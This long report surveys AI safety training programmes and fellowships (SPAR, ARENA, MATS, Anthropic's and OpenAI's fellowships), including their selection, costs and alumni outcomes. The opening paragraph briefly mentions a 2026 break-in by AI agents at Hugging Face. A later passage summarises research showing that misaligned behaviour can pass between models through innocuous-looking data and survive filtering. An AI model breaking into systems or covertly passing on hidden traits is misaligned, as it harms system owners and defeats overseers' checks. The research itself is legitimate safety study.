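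Kairos, the nonprofit that now runs SPAR, reports 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries for autumn 2025. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, according to SPAR. That summer, Kairos (2026) reported that applications had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. It expected to take well over 500 mentees, or about one applicant in twelve. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones had also grown. Applicants often mentioned recent news, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

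Some mentees go on to longer fellowships. Among 218 current and former MATS participants, 13 had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, in either direction. SPAR also lists conference papers and jobs among its participants' achievements, but doesn't report what proportion had either.

### MLAB

The bootcamps teach people to build and test machine-learning systems quickly. Redwood Research held the first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January 2022, with 28 participants. Lightcone, the rationalist organisation behind LessWrong, co-organised it and so helped start one of the clearest machine-learning routes into AI safety.

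Redwood Research (2022) described a schedule of about eight hours of pair programming a day, plus lectures and reading. In the first week, participants built an image-recognition network from scratch and wrote their own version of parts of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In the second week, they rebuilt two language models, BERT and GPT-2. The third week covered reinforcement learning, ways to split a large model across several processors, and methods for studying the inner workings of language models. Participants could spend an optional fourth week on projects.

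Participants were surprised by how little of the main curriculum covered alignment. Buck Shlegeris, who helped prepare it, thought safety research on machine-learning systems needs basically the same skills as any other work on them. People could apply those skills to alignment later.

Because the skills were so general, Redwood strongly favoured applicants who wanted to work on AI alignment or another part of effective altruism. It also wanted strong programmers who knew about a year of university mathematics, and it tested them online before talking to them.

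Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants, and another person turned down an offer. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start a job immediately, so three hires from the rest is a high rate. Redwood had effectively watched them work for weeks before deciding. It planned about 40 places for a second MLAB that August.

The same summer, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, ran a long course for students called Machine Learning Safety Scholars. The center's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* (2022) reports 63 graduates.

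### ARENA

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) built its curriculum partly on MLAB's. Its second round ran for six weeks in May and June 2023. The programme now lasts five weeks and takes place in London, in an office shared by several AI safety organisations. The first week is an optional refresher on neural networks. Participants then spend a week on language models and their inner workings, a week on reinforcement learning, and a week on evaluations, which test whether a model can or will do dangerous things. They finish with a project and careers advice.

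ARENA (2026) describes its programme as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Applicants for the May 2026 round took a coding test, then had an interview. ARENA looked for technical ability, especially in Python, and for people likely to work on safety rather than general AI development, which uses the same skills. Of the 26 who finished, eight were already doing AI safety work or a fellowship when they joined, and another eight were doctoral students. The average participant had much more experience than the Cambridge newcomer who didn't know whether the reading group required machine learning.

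| Round | Dates | Applications | Participants | Full-time safety roles confirmed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | Sept–Oct 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 4 |
| ARENA 5.0 | Apr–May 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 8, most of them arranged before the course |
| ARENA 6.0 | Sept–Oct 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 4 |
| ARENA 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | About 370 | 29 | None reported; 4 people in hiring processes |
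| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 6, all arranged before the course |

ARENA tripled its intake from 11 people in early 2024 to 33 that autumn. Its intake has not grown since, although applications have. Almost everyone who starts finishes. In the May 2026 round, one of the 27 people who started left partway through.

ARENA's participants seem to learn a lot. In the latest round, their average confidence in building one standard kind of reinforcement-learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They guessed that the whole curriculum would have taken them 9.6 weeks alone. One participant doubted that ARENA had taught the material much faster than self-study would have, but credited it with "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Participants rated their own skills, and ARENA does not compare their ratings with those of applicants it rejected.

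The job figures are harder to interpret. All six people with jobs confirmed in June 2026 had their offers before they arrived, so ARENA can't be credited with those jobs. ARENA also found in 2025 that several participants had come to prepare for work they had already secured. Two others in the June 2026 group were in hiring processes that began because they were at ARENA, which is better evidence of an effect, though a small one. The counts also exclude anyone hired after the last day.

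The course is expensive compared with a reading group. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895, and its 2025 page of the same title records another of £817,200. If the larger grant paid for the three rounds from April 2025 to February 2026, it came to roughly £9,700 per participant, over 20 times the cost of a place on the 2022 introductory course.

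Many people with jobs or children also cannot spend five weeks in London. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) offers a 14-week, part-time alternative. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* presents it as a way to reach skilled engineers who cannot leave their families or careers for months.

### How student groups separated from effective altruism

When Open Philanthropy ran its survey in 2020, students who wanted to discuss AI often did so in general EA groups, alongside people more interested in global poverty or animal welfare. Some separate AI safety groups already existed, including those whose leaders tested Ngo's syllabus in early 2021. Students at Harvard and MIT started others in 2022, and by spring 2023 Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford had them too.

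The new groups kept much of the older method. The weekly facilitated seminar, which AGI Safety Fundamentals made standard, was modelled on the "EA Fellowship", a discussion course for people new to effective altruism. But a computer-science student could now join an AI safety group without first taking an interest in EA.

Support for organisers took longer to separate. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety groups through its University Organizer Fellowship, while the Centre for Effective Altruism's groups team started the Fieldbuilder Support Program to mentor their organisers. Kairos, founded in mid-2024, took over that program and SPAR. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* lists an October 2024 Open Philanthropy grant of $886,285 to provide AI safety groups with advising, workshops and mentorship.

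In July 2025, Open Philanthropy handed the funding of AI safety student groups to Kairos, while EA groups had to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism. AI safety organisers could now get money and advice without going through an EA organisation, although Open Philanthropy still funded Kairos.

Kairos combined the two older schemes into the Pathfinder Fellowship. Each group gets $500 at first, then a budget that its organisers draft with a mentor. Organisers spend the money on things like food and room hire, using a capped payment card. They also have regular calls with a more experienced organiser and can use a library of articles on running a group. Only some graduate students can get a stipend, so most organisers are effectively volunteers. Applicants submit written answers and recordings of themselves answering two short questions (Pathfinder, 2026).

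### Kairos in 2026

Kairos says Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. In 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos plans to pay regional organisers who each look after several groups, start new groups at leading universities and set up residencies where organisers can learn from one another.

Kairos has also taken over the Global Challenges Project, a series of short workshops for students on risks from AI and biotechnology. Good Ventures records an earlier grant of $441,000 for the project. Kairos expected to run six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. It considers the workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard about AI safety to start working on it full-time.

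Since April 2026, Kairos has argued that the field has a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. It uses "generalists" to mean people who can run programmes, manage operations or start organisations. The courses and bootcamps were built mostly for future researchers, so Kairos helped launch a residency for generalists.

Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members of their group found AI safety roles that year. They call the year an outlier, so the figure is a poor guide to what the average group achieves.

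Kairos found about 80 past participants across all its programmes who went on to full-time jobs at organisations it considers central to AI safety. An AI agent searched for past participants, then staff checked each case. Kairos believes it was the main influence on a large fraction of the 80, because many had taken part in no other AI safety programme and because its surveys before and after each programme showed changes. It does not say how many participants the search covered, though SPAR alone had 309 mentees in one round. Kairos also has no comparison group, and some of the thousands of people it rejects from SPAR will find jobs anyway.

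Kairos also estimates that the most promising people now take five to nine months to start making a difference, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. The new estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of SPAR mentees and the top third of Pathfinder organisers. Some of these people have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. If the estimate is right, they will appear in hiring figures much sooner after their training than earlier recruits did.

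## MATS and mentored research, 2021 to 2026

MATS pays people to do AI safety research full-time for ten to twelve weeks under an experienced researcher, and most then stay for at least six more months. This takes far more time than SPAR's part-time projects. Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, said in January 2026 that it had had 446 fellows in total, in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. MATS began as an attempt to produce more theorists, but most of its fellows now run experiments on AI models.

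### Getting in

Applicants choose one or more of seven tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. For the MATS fellowship starting in January 2027, they first described their background, answered written questions, took a 20-minute reasoning test and gave contact details for two references. Empirical-track applicants who passed this stage then took one or two tests of research judgement and technical skill. The coding test takes three to five hours.

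Each track contains several streams. A stream is one mentor, or a group of mentors, with a shared research agenda. Applicants rank the streams they want to join. MATS's *Summer 2026* compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors then read the applications, often interview applicants or set them a piece of work, and rank the ones they want. MATS combines the two sets of rankings to decide who gets an offer. It contacts only some applicants' references, using a form with its own questions.

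Mentors can set demanding tests of their own. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small research project and present whatever they find. Kidd likes this kind of test because it closely resembles the job.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that in the round before January 2026, MATS accepted 4 or 5% of those who filled in the first form and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular streams. Two years earlier, it had accepted 15% of 429 applicants, with rates for individual mentors ranging from 2.6% to 33%.

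For winter 2024–25, MATS received applications from 87 would-be mentors, who together wanted 223 fellows when it expected to take about 80. Twelve advisers from safety nonprofits, AI labs, think tanks and grant-makers scored the applications out of ten. MATS generally accepted mentors who averaged 7 or more, and picked some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research.

MATS calls this system a "chain of trust", because it chooses the advisers, who choose the mentors, who choose the fellows. This means its staff don't have to be experts in every branch of the field, but a newcomer's chances depend partly on which research questions established people already like. A LessWrong commenter complained that statistics about anonymous advisers gave outsiders very little to check, and MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers. One was Marius Hobbhahn, who had been a MATS fellow two years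 earlier.

### The fellowship and its extension

Fellows work in Berkeley or London, with free housing and meals and a budget for computing. Most spend the first weeks settling on a project with their mentor. The "megastream" is a large group of mentors who run experiments on language models. Its fellows start by hearing project pitches from dozens of researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, then try some projects out for about a week and submit their preferences. The researcher who pitched a project normally becomes its main mentor.

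Fellows write a research plan about halfway through the programme and present a poster at the end. They can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS decides whom to extend based on the mentor's endorsement and double-blind reviews of the plan and poster. About 75% of fellows continue, so the extension accounts for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS.

A few months is often too short to finish a paper, and the extension gives people time to do so. In the 2024 extension, which lasted only four months, 75% of the 36 participants published results as a paper, an online post or code, according to MATS.

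Nina Panickssery's career shows MATS working as its organisers would like. She joined in summer 2023 with Evan Hubinger as her mentor, and worked with him and others on a method for steering language models. The method compares a model's internal activity on paired examples that do and don't show some behaviour, such as making up facts. Adding the average difference to the model's activity as it runs produces more of the behaviour, and subtracting it produces less. Their paper on the method won an award at a major conference in 2024. MATS reports that Panickssery then joined Anthropic, where Hubinger also works, and has since mentored MATS fellows.

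### What a newcomer gains

MATS has held career fairs, but it has no jobs waiting for its fellows, who have to apply to employers like anyone else. Kidd thinks that to get hired, they need a good piece of finished research, enough technical skill, and references from people the employer trusts.

Mentors spend at least an hour a week with each fellow, and some spend much more. They can stop a beginner from spending two months on a question somebody has already answered. They also see the fellow's work for long enough to judge it, and some work at organisations that are hiring. In winter 2023–24, mentors assessed 56 fellows and thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, but only 41% could get an offer from an AI lab's safety team in that time.

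In a 2024 survey, MATS found that alumni got the least from mentors who had very little time or little mentoring experience. 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, while 72% said the same of mentorship.

Most fellows meet every week with a research manager, a member of MATS's staff. Managers help with stalled projects, comment on research plans, and advise on careers and job applications. MATS separated this support from the mentor's assessment so that fellows could admit to problems they would not take to their mentor. The benefit seems fairly small. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 estimated that research management had saved them ten productive hours, and valued it at $1,000. It probably helps fellows get hired mostly by helping them finish a paper on time.

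A mentor's reference matters because research ability is hard to judge from a CV. According to Kidd, hiring managers tell him they have money and vacancies but can't find enough people who are worth the extra management time. A mentor who has worked with someone for three months, or for a year with the extension, can say whether that person is worth it. In a small field, the employer may well know the mentor.

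Applicants need two references to get into MATS. MATS says that its strongest candidates have credible references and a record of research or relevant skill, and advises others to build these through programmes such as SPAR and ARENA. A capable person who knows no researchers is better off than in 2017, because each step now has open applications, but they may still need a reference from a smaller programme before they can compete for a place at MATS.

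### From a Stanford trial to three cohorts a year

In late 2021, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a six-week trial of ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS) to get more people working on alignment theory. Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, was the only mentor. Each participant rewrote an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post, more clearly and fully.

The pilot took participants by nomination from Richard Ngo's introductory course, with no open applications. Kidd remembers about five people going on to the first research programme. He credits Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang with founding MATS. Zhang soon left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, and Kidd and Christian Smith took over. MATS became an independent nonprofit in 2024.

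| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Applications, stipend and tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–22 | About 5 | 1 | By nomination; alignment theory |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | — |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | Each mentor set selection questions |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | — | $40 an hour |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 429 applicants; $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | At least four governance mentors |
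| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 87 mentor applicants; five tracks: oversight and control, evaluations, interpretability, governance, agency |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 115 mentor applicants; the same five tracks |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | Over 50 | The same five areas, plus security |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | $5,000 a month; tracks regrouped by type of work, such as empirical research and theory |
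| Autumn 2026 | — | — | $5,000 a month; seven tracks, with biosecurity and founding organisations added |

The 2025 cohorts had a total of 175 fellows, and the first two cohorts of 2026 had room for 207. MATS then added its first autumn cohort, which ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026, as part of a move to three fellowships a year. Kidd estimated in January that applications were growing by 40 to 70% a year, faster than the number of places.

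Funding has limited this growth at least as much as the supply of mentors. In 2023, MATS surveyed its alumni and found that they would have taken part for $2,160 a month on average. It cut the stipend by a quarter for the next cohort and could then afford about 18 more fellows. The survey could not reach people who had stayed away because the pay was too low. The winter 2027 stipend is $19,200 for 12 weeks, which is about the same monthly pay as before the cut, not adjusted for inflation.

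### From theorists to experimenters

The first programme after the pilot still aimed mainly at theory. In SERI MATS's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the organisers said they hoped to create a strong "alignment theory community" whose members shared housing and offices. According to MATS's *Summer 2022* and *Winter 2023*, the next two cohorts had mentors from MIRI, but also from organisations that worked directly with large models, including OpenAI in the summer and Anthropic in the winter.

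The 17 mentors SERI announced in October 2022 were a mixed group. John Wentworth was an independent theorist who published mostly on LessWrong. Nate Soares ran MIRI, Andrew Critch had co-founded CFAR, and Vanessa Kosoy was a mathematician long associated with MIRI. The list also included Nanda, who analyzed small neural networks to see how they worked, and Dan Hendrycks and Owain Evans, who tested what language models know and how they behave.

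The list MATS announced a year later included none of those four theorists. Most of the people on it did experiments, including Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research and several members of Sam Bowman's group at New York University. Kosoy later joined the final line-up, but 52% of the presentations that winter were about interpretability. By then the programme had changed its name from ML Alignment Theory Scholars to ML Alignment & Theory Scholars.

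Some MATS fellows continued to work on theory. MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport* describes how Rapoport, a mathematician with a PhD in geometric group theory, worked in summer 2024 with the theorist Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on how different minds might arrive at the same concepts. One of the mentors of another fellow in that cohort had previously been at MIRI, according to MATS's *Matthew Farr*. The summer 2026 programme offered a stream in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Its mentor, Abram Demski, told applicants that their fit depended on "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". The Alignment Research Center, the theoretical institute that Paul Christiano founded, also had a stream and wanted people with a strong background in mathematics.

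In 2022, at least 4 of the 17 mentors worked on this theory: Wentworth, Soares, Critch and Kosoy. In winter 2024–25, the agency track, where most of it belonged, had 6 of the 38 mentors and 10 of the 77 fellows. Theory's share of mentors seems to have fallen from about a quarter or more to 16%, though the number of theorists may have stayed the same or even grown. The comparison is rough because the agency track also includes research on how AI systems cooperate, some of which is experimental.

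The advisers do not seem to have selected against theory. Agency researchers made up 17% of mentor applicants that winter and 16% of the mentors MATS accepted. Interpretability fell from 28% of applicants to 18% of mentors, while oversight and control, which covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit the damage if one misbehaves, rose from 21% to 29%. Half of the twelve advisers worked on control or on attacking systems to find their weaknesses, and only one worked on agent foundations.

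Some of the change also happened within individual careers, where a list of names would not show it. Hubinger was helping people rewrite theoretical forum posts in 2021, and less than two years later he was working with Panickssery on experiments with Llama 2.

### The 2024 alumni survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed all alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%.

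Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship in alignment or control and 29% doing research independently. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for 40%, and a PhD for 20%. Since leaving, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

During or after MATS, 68% of alumni had published alignment research. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45%, so people who trained in a mentored programme were still writing for the rationalist community's forum. A post can be excellent research, but it doesn't have to get past a reviewer, so the 68% is not a count of alumni with conference papers.

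MATS first reported that 7% of respondents had gone into work that makes AI more capable, then corrected the figure to 1.4%. The first figure included two people who finished too late to belong to the four cohorts surveyed, and two others who replied after MATS collected its data. MATS listed three such alumni in all, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

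The main result, that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, is very uncertain because 85 of the roughly 157 MATS alumni at that point didn't reply. Of those who did, 56 said they were working on alignment. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing so and 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who have left a field are probably less likely to fill in a form about it, so the real figure was probably below 78%.

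### The 80% figure

MATS now reports a slightly higher figure. In a 2026 notice, it said that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded safety startups that are still active (MATS). This covers more cohorts than the 2024 survey. After that survey, MATS said it was looking up where each former fellow had ended up, because the survey answers were incomplete and the information was usually public. If the newer figure comes from that search, non-response is much less of a problem.

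Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of all 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, but he added that some of them were independent researchers living on grants. That is still a generous definition, since a grant is not a permanent job. By December 2026, MATS put the figure at 75% for everyone who had finished before 2026. The lower figure doesn't show that MATS has got worse, because recent fellows may just have had less time to find work.

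The two results, 78% and about 80%, don't measure quite the same thing, so they don't necessarily show a steady record. Together, they still make it likely that a large majority of MATS fellows stay in AI safety for at least a few years.

### How much MATS changed

It is much harder to tell how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this combined figure doesn't show how many chose "probably" rather than the weaker "possibly". Only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better, and 10% said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months.

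When MATS asked how it had helped people progress in job applications, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them something employers could recognise, and 8% said it had not helped at all. Respondents were recalling a period that most of them had enjoyed, and they had to guess how they would have done without it. One wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". A founder is well placed to say how a company started, but can't know what they would have founded instead.

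At the start of the programme, before they knew how it would go, participants in the winter 2023–24 cohort were asked what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. In reply, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said the same with a mentor, and 21% said work unrelated to alignment at a technology company. More than a third expected to be doing alignment research anyway, though perhaps not for long.

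Selection makes the effect of MATS on its alumni's careers look larger than it is. A programme that accepts one applicant in twenty, after coding tests, references and a mentor's own work test, picks people whom other employers would also want to hire. As MATS gets more selective, each cohort could do better than the last even if the teaching had no effect.

MATS could get a fairer estimate of its effect by drawing lots among applicants close to the cut-off, then checking two years later where those admitted and those rejected worked. Kidd has discussed online what MATS might learn by randomising admission to a cohort. The experiment would be unpopular with mentors, who now choose their own fellows and give up research time to supervise them.

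### Whether MATS is a machine-learning route

MATS tells applicants that machine-learning experience is "helpful but not required", and says that many successful fellows came from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. It first used an outside coding test for winter 2023–24. The test measured general programming, yet 40% of the fellows MATS accepted had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants.

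A person can therefore get into MATS without knowing much machine learning, but will probably learn a lot of it there. In winter 2024–25, 59 of the 77 fellows (77%) had mentors in oversight and control, interpretability or evaluations, where most of the work involves experiments on models. MATS (2026) lists 54 posters from the following winter, 40 of them in those three areas or security. For these fellows, MATS is a machine-learning route because it mainly trains and tests their skill at this kind of research.

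A count of machine-learning recruits that included all MATS alumni would be too high, most of all for the early years. The label doesn't fit the pilot, which trained people by having them rewrite forum posts, and it fits only part of the 2022 programmes. Thomas Larsen had Wentworth and Soares as mentors, continued his MATS research at MIRI, and then left to found an organisation that lobbied for AI regulation, yet he would be counted alongside Panickssery. Even today the label is wrong for fellows in agent foundations or policy.

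Going through MATS, like doing a PhD, doesn't show where somebody first heard about AI risk. The programme expects applicants to know roughly as much about AI safety as someone who has taken a BlueDot course, so most of them must have encountered the subject elsewhere first. One alumnus wrote in the 2024 survey, "Besides reading the sequences, MATS was the most significant event of my life."

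## The spread of fellowships to labs and other hosts, 2023 to 2026

By 2026, someone MATS had turned down could apply to at least a dozen other fellowships. Most offer the same kind of paid, mentored research. Nonprofits run most of them, but Anthropic and OpenAI also have their own, which let the companies watch people work before deciding whether to hire them.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

In the year before Anthropic started its fellowship programme, its researchers completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* dates the launch to December 2024. Anthropic planned a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals, and wanted each fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. It later shortened the programme to four months and admitted more people. By autumn 2026,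 it had taken more than 200 fellows.

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026, also as a pilot.

| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a possible extension | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
| Who can apply | People with a strong technical background, fluent Python and the right to work in the US, UK or Canada | Researchers, engineers and practitioners, including social scientists and privacy specialists |
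| Pay | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | A monthly stipend; the amount is in the application form |
| Compute | About $15,000 a month | API credits and other support, but no access to internal systems |
| Choice of project | Mentors pitch ideas; fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor | Independent research in OpenAI's priority areas, with an OpenAI mentor |
| Later hiring | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic | None yet, as the first cohort is still working |

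Anthropic pays its fellows about $16,700 a month, more than three times the $5,000 that MATS paid in autumn 2026, though MATS also covered housing and meals. Anthropic also budgets nearly twice MATS's $8,000 a month for compute, the processing power for experiments.

Neither company asks for a PhD. Anthropic doesn't require publications or machine-learning experience either, but it checks references, sets technical tests, and interviews applicants about research. It doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, which excludes many people whom a remote programme like SPAR can reach.

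One of the best-known fellowship projects is on "subliminal learning". The fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model picked up the preference, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after careful filtering, but only when both models came from the same base model. One of the mentors was Owain Evans, who was listed as a MATS mentor in 2022.

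Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in working there full-time. It told applicants for its May and July 2026 cohorts that over 40% of earlier fellows had received an offer. The later figure of 35% counts only people who joined and covers more cohorts, so it isn't evidence that the programme's record has got worse. If most of the 200 fellows had finished by then, Anthropic hired perhaps 60 or 70 of them in under two years. Some would probably have got jobs there without the fellowship.

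The prospects for OpenAI's fellows are less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced the program hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI closed both in 2024 and a third, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. A fellow who does well may therefore have fewer safety teams to apply to at OpenAI than a few years ago.

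### Astra, Pivotal, ERA and LASR

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, is involved in three of these programmes. It manages applications for Anthropic's fellowship and runs the Berkeley workspace for those fellows, provides desks for OpenAI's fellows, and has its own fellowship, Astra. Astra lasts five months and has one stream for empirical research and another for strategy and governance. Constellation pays fellows $8,400 a month, gives each empirical fellow about $15,000 a month for compute, and helps foreign applicants with visas. Fellows can also make contacts among the more than 300 people who visit the centre every week. *Astra Fellowship*, a 2026 call for applicants, reports that 80% of the first cohort found full-time safety jobs.

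Pivotal Research's fellowship is closer to MATS in design. It brings about 25 fellows at a time to the London office where ARENA also teaches. For nine weeks, each fellow meets weekly with an outside mentor and separately with a research manager. Fellows with strong projects can apply for up to six more months of funding, and about 90% of applicants in the last cohort received it. Pivotal has 129 alumni from seven cohorts.

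ERA offers researchers and entrepreneurs a funded ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England, according to *ERA*, a notice from C2D3, a University of Cambridge research centre. LASR Labs, in London, is smaller, with 12 to 16 people per cohort. It has told applicants that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) found that LASR had published this figure only in recruitment posts. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, Astra, ERA and Anthropic's fellowship. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. None had published a comparison with people it rejected, so careful selection could explain much of a figure like 80 or 90%, as with MATS. MATS replied that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, had made several detailed studies of the programme's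 impact but kept them private.

### Government hiring

Some fellows go to work for governments. MATS told applicants in 2024 that the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and was then called the AI Safety Institute, had supplied mentors to MATS and hired its alumni. Pivotal's alumni have gone there too. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a fellow whose place is funded by Singapore's institute. Public bodies now use the same programmes as the labs, though the number of people each has hired is unclear from these examples.

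Policy jobs are harder to reach by this route. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He heard that many candidates with strong technical skills didn't know which agencies exist, what powers they have, or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Interviewees thought people learned this mainly by working in government, and they preferred placements in policy offices to solo policy projects. Teichman did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, so this finding is less certain. Some government posts also require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, which fellowships can't provide.

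### How many fellows there are

The best-known estimate of the total number of fellows comes from Weronika Żurek, who in April 2026 reviewed recent writing about hiring in AI safety. Thomas-Walters reports that Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships that year.

That was a forecast made in spring, and the programmes described above account for less than half of it. MATS had room for 207 fellows in its first two cohorts of 2026, before it added an autumn one. Anthropic took nearly two years to reach 200 fellows, and Pivotal and LASR are much smaller. Even with generous guesses for Astra, ERA and OpenAI, these programmes together offer well under 1,000 places a year. The estimate must therefore include many smaller fellowships, or part-time programmes such as SPAR, which expected more than 500 mentees in a single round. The number is probably far higher than in 2021,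 but the exact figure is weak evidence.

Żurek also wrote that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, citing research she had not yet published. The rates that programmes have published are mostly a little higher. Pivotal says it typically accepts about 3%, though it used a slightly higher estimate in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* It estimates that similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026, a rate of between 5 and 6%. It used a language model to grade the first stage because there were so many applications.

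These rates depend on who counts as an applicant, since the MATS rate is higher if it excludes people who did not complete every stage. By either count, MATS has become much more selective since summer 2022, when it accepted a third of applicants, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

Low acceptance rates at each programme also make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several. If 1,000 people apply to the same five fellowships, each with 40 places, every fellowship accepts 4% of its applicants. But 200 people, or 20%, get in if nobody takes two places. The real figure is unknown because the programmes don't publish a combined list of applicants.

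### Where 647 fellows went

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* contains the largest set of records on what happens to fellows. Christopher Clay searched LinkedIn by hand and found 647 people who had taken part in one of nine fellowships. He chose programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job. Some train researchers, while others place people in policy or journalism. He also recorded which other fellowships each person had done, and whether they did them before or after that one.

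| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI, for research on AI governance | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos, for policy careers in Europe | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart, for technical research | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine programmes | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

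Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This estimate is much less reliable than the rest of the data, because he used AI tools to extract the jobs, had no formal definition of safety work, and later said he had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, were at frontier labs but not on safety teams. Their training may have helped a company build more capable models.

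Clay estimates that the sample covers at most about half of all alumni. It probably overrepresents those who stayed in the field, since people who left have less reason to keep a safety fellowship on a public CV. Jobs at nonprofits may also be easier to recognise as safety work than jobs at large companies.

### One person, several programmes

The records of movement between programmes are more reliable, though still incomplete. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Technical researchers moved most often between MATS and SPAR, with 13 moves. There were also nine moves between MATS and AI Safety Camp, an older part-time research programme, and seven between MATS and ARENA. In governance, there were 13 between ERA and GovAI, whose three-month fellowship takes both beginners and experienced researchers (GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*). The true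 numbers are likely to be higher, since people often leave junior programmes off their profiles once they have done a more prestigious one.

Jazon Szabo, one of ERA's fellows in summer 2026, had a PhD in AI alignment from King's College London and had already completed both LASR and MATS. Adding up the three programmes' alumni lists would count him three times. LASR and MATS could also count his place at ERA as evidence that he had stayed in AI safety, and if he takes a job afterwards, all three could each count that too. Pivotal already lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places where its alumni have gone to work.

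The totals for Clay's nine programmes add up to 665, which is 18 more than the number of people in his data, presumably because some of them belong to two programmes. Across the whole field the gap could be much larger. Żurek's 2,000 to 2,500 is best understood as the number of fellowship places people complete in a year. The number of new people entering the field through fellowships must be lower, but nobody has measured how much lower.

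A second fellowship may be worthwhile, since three months may be too short for someone changing careers. A mathematician, for example, might need one programme to learn how to run experiments and another to finish a paper. But some people may take a second fellowship because they couldn't get a job after the first, and Clay's data can't separate these two groups.

### The shortage of senior researchers

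Teichman's interviews help explain why a fellow might not find a job even when employers have money. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations without enough senior staff therefore hire people who need almost no supervision and turn down promising candidates who would need a year of help.

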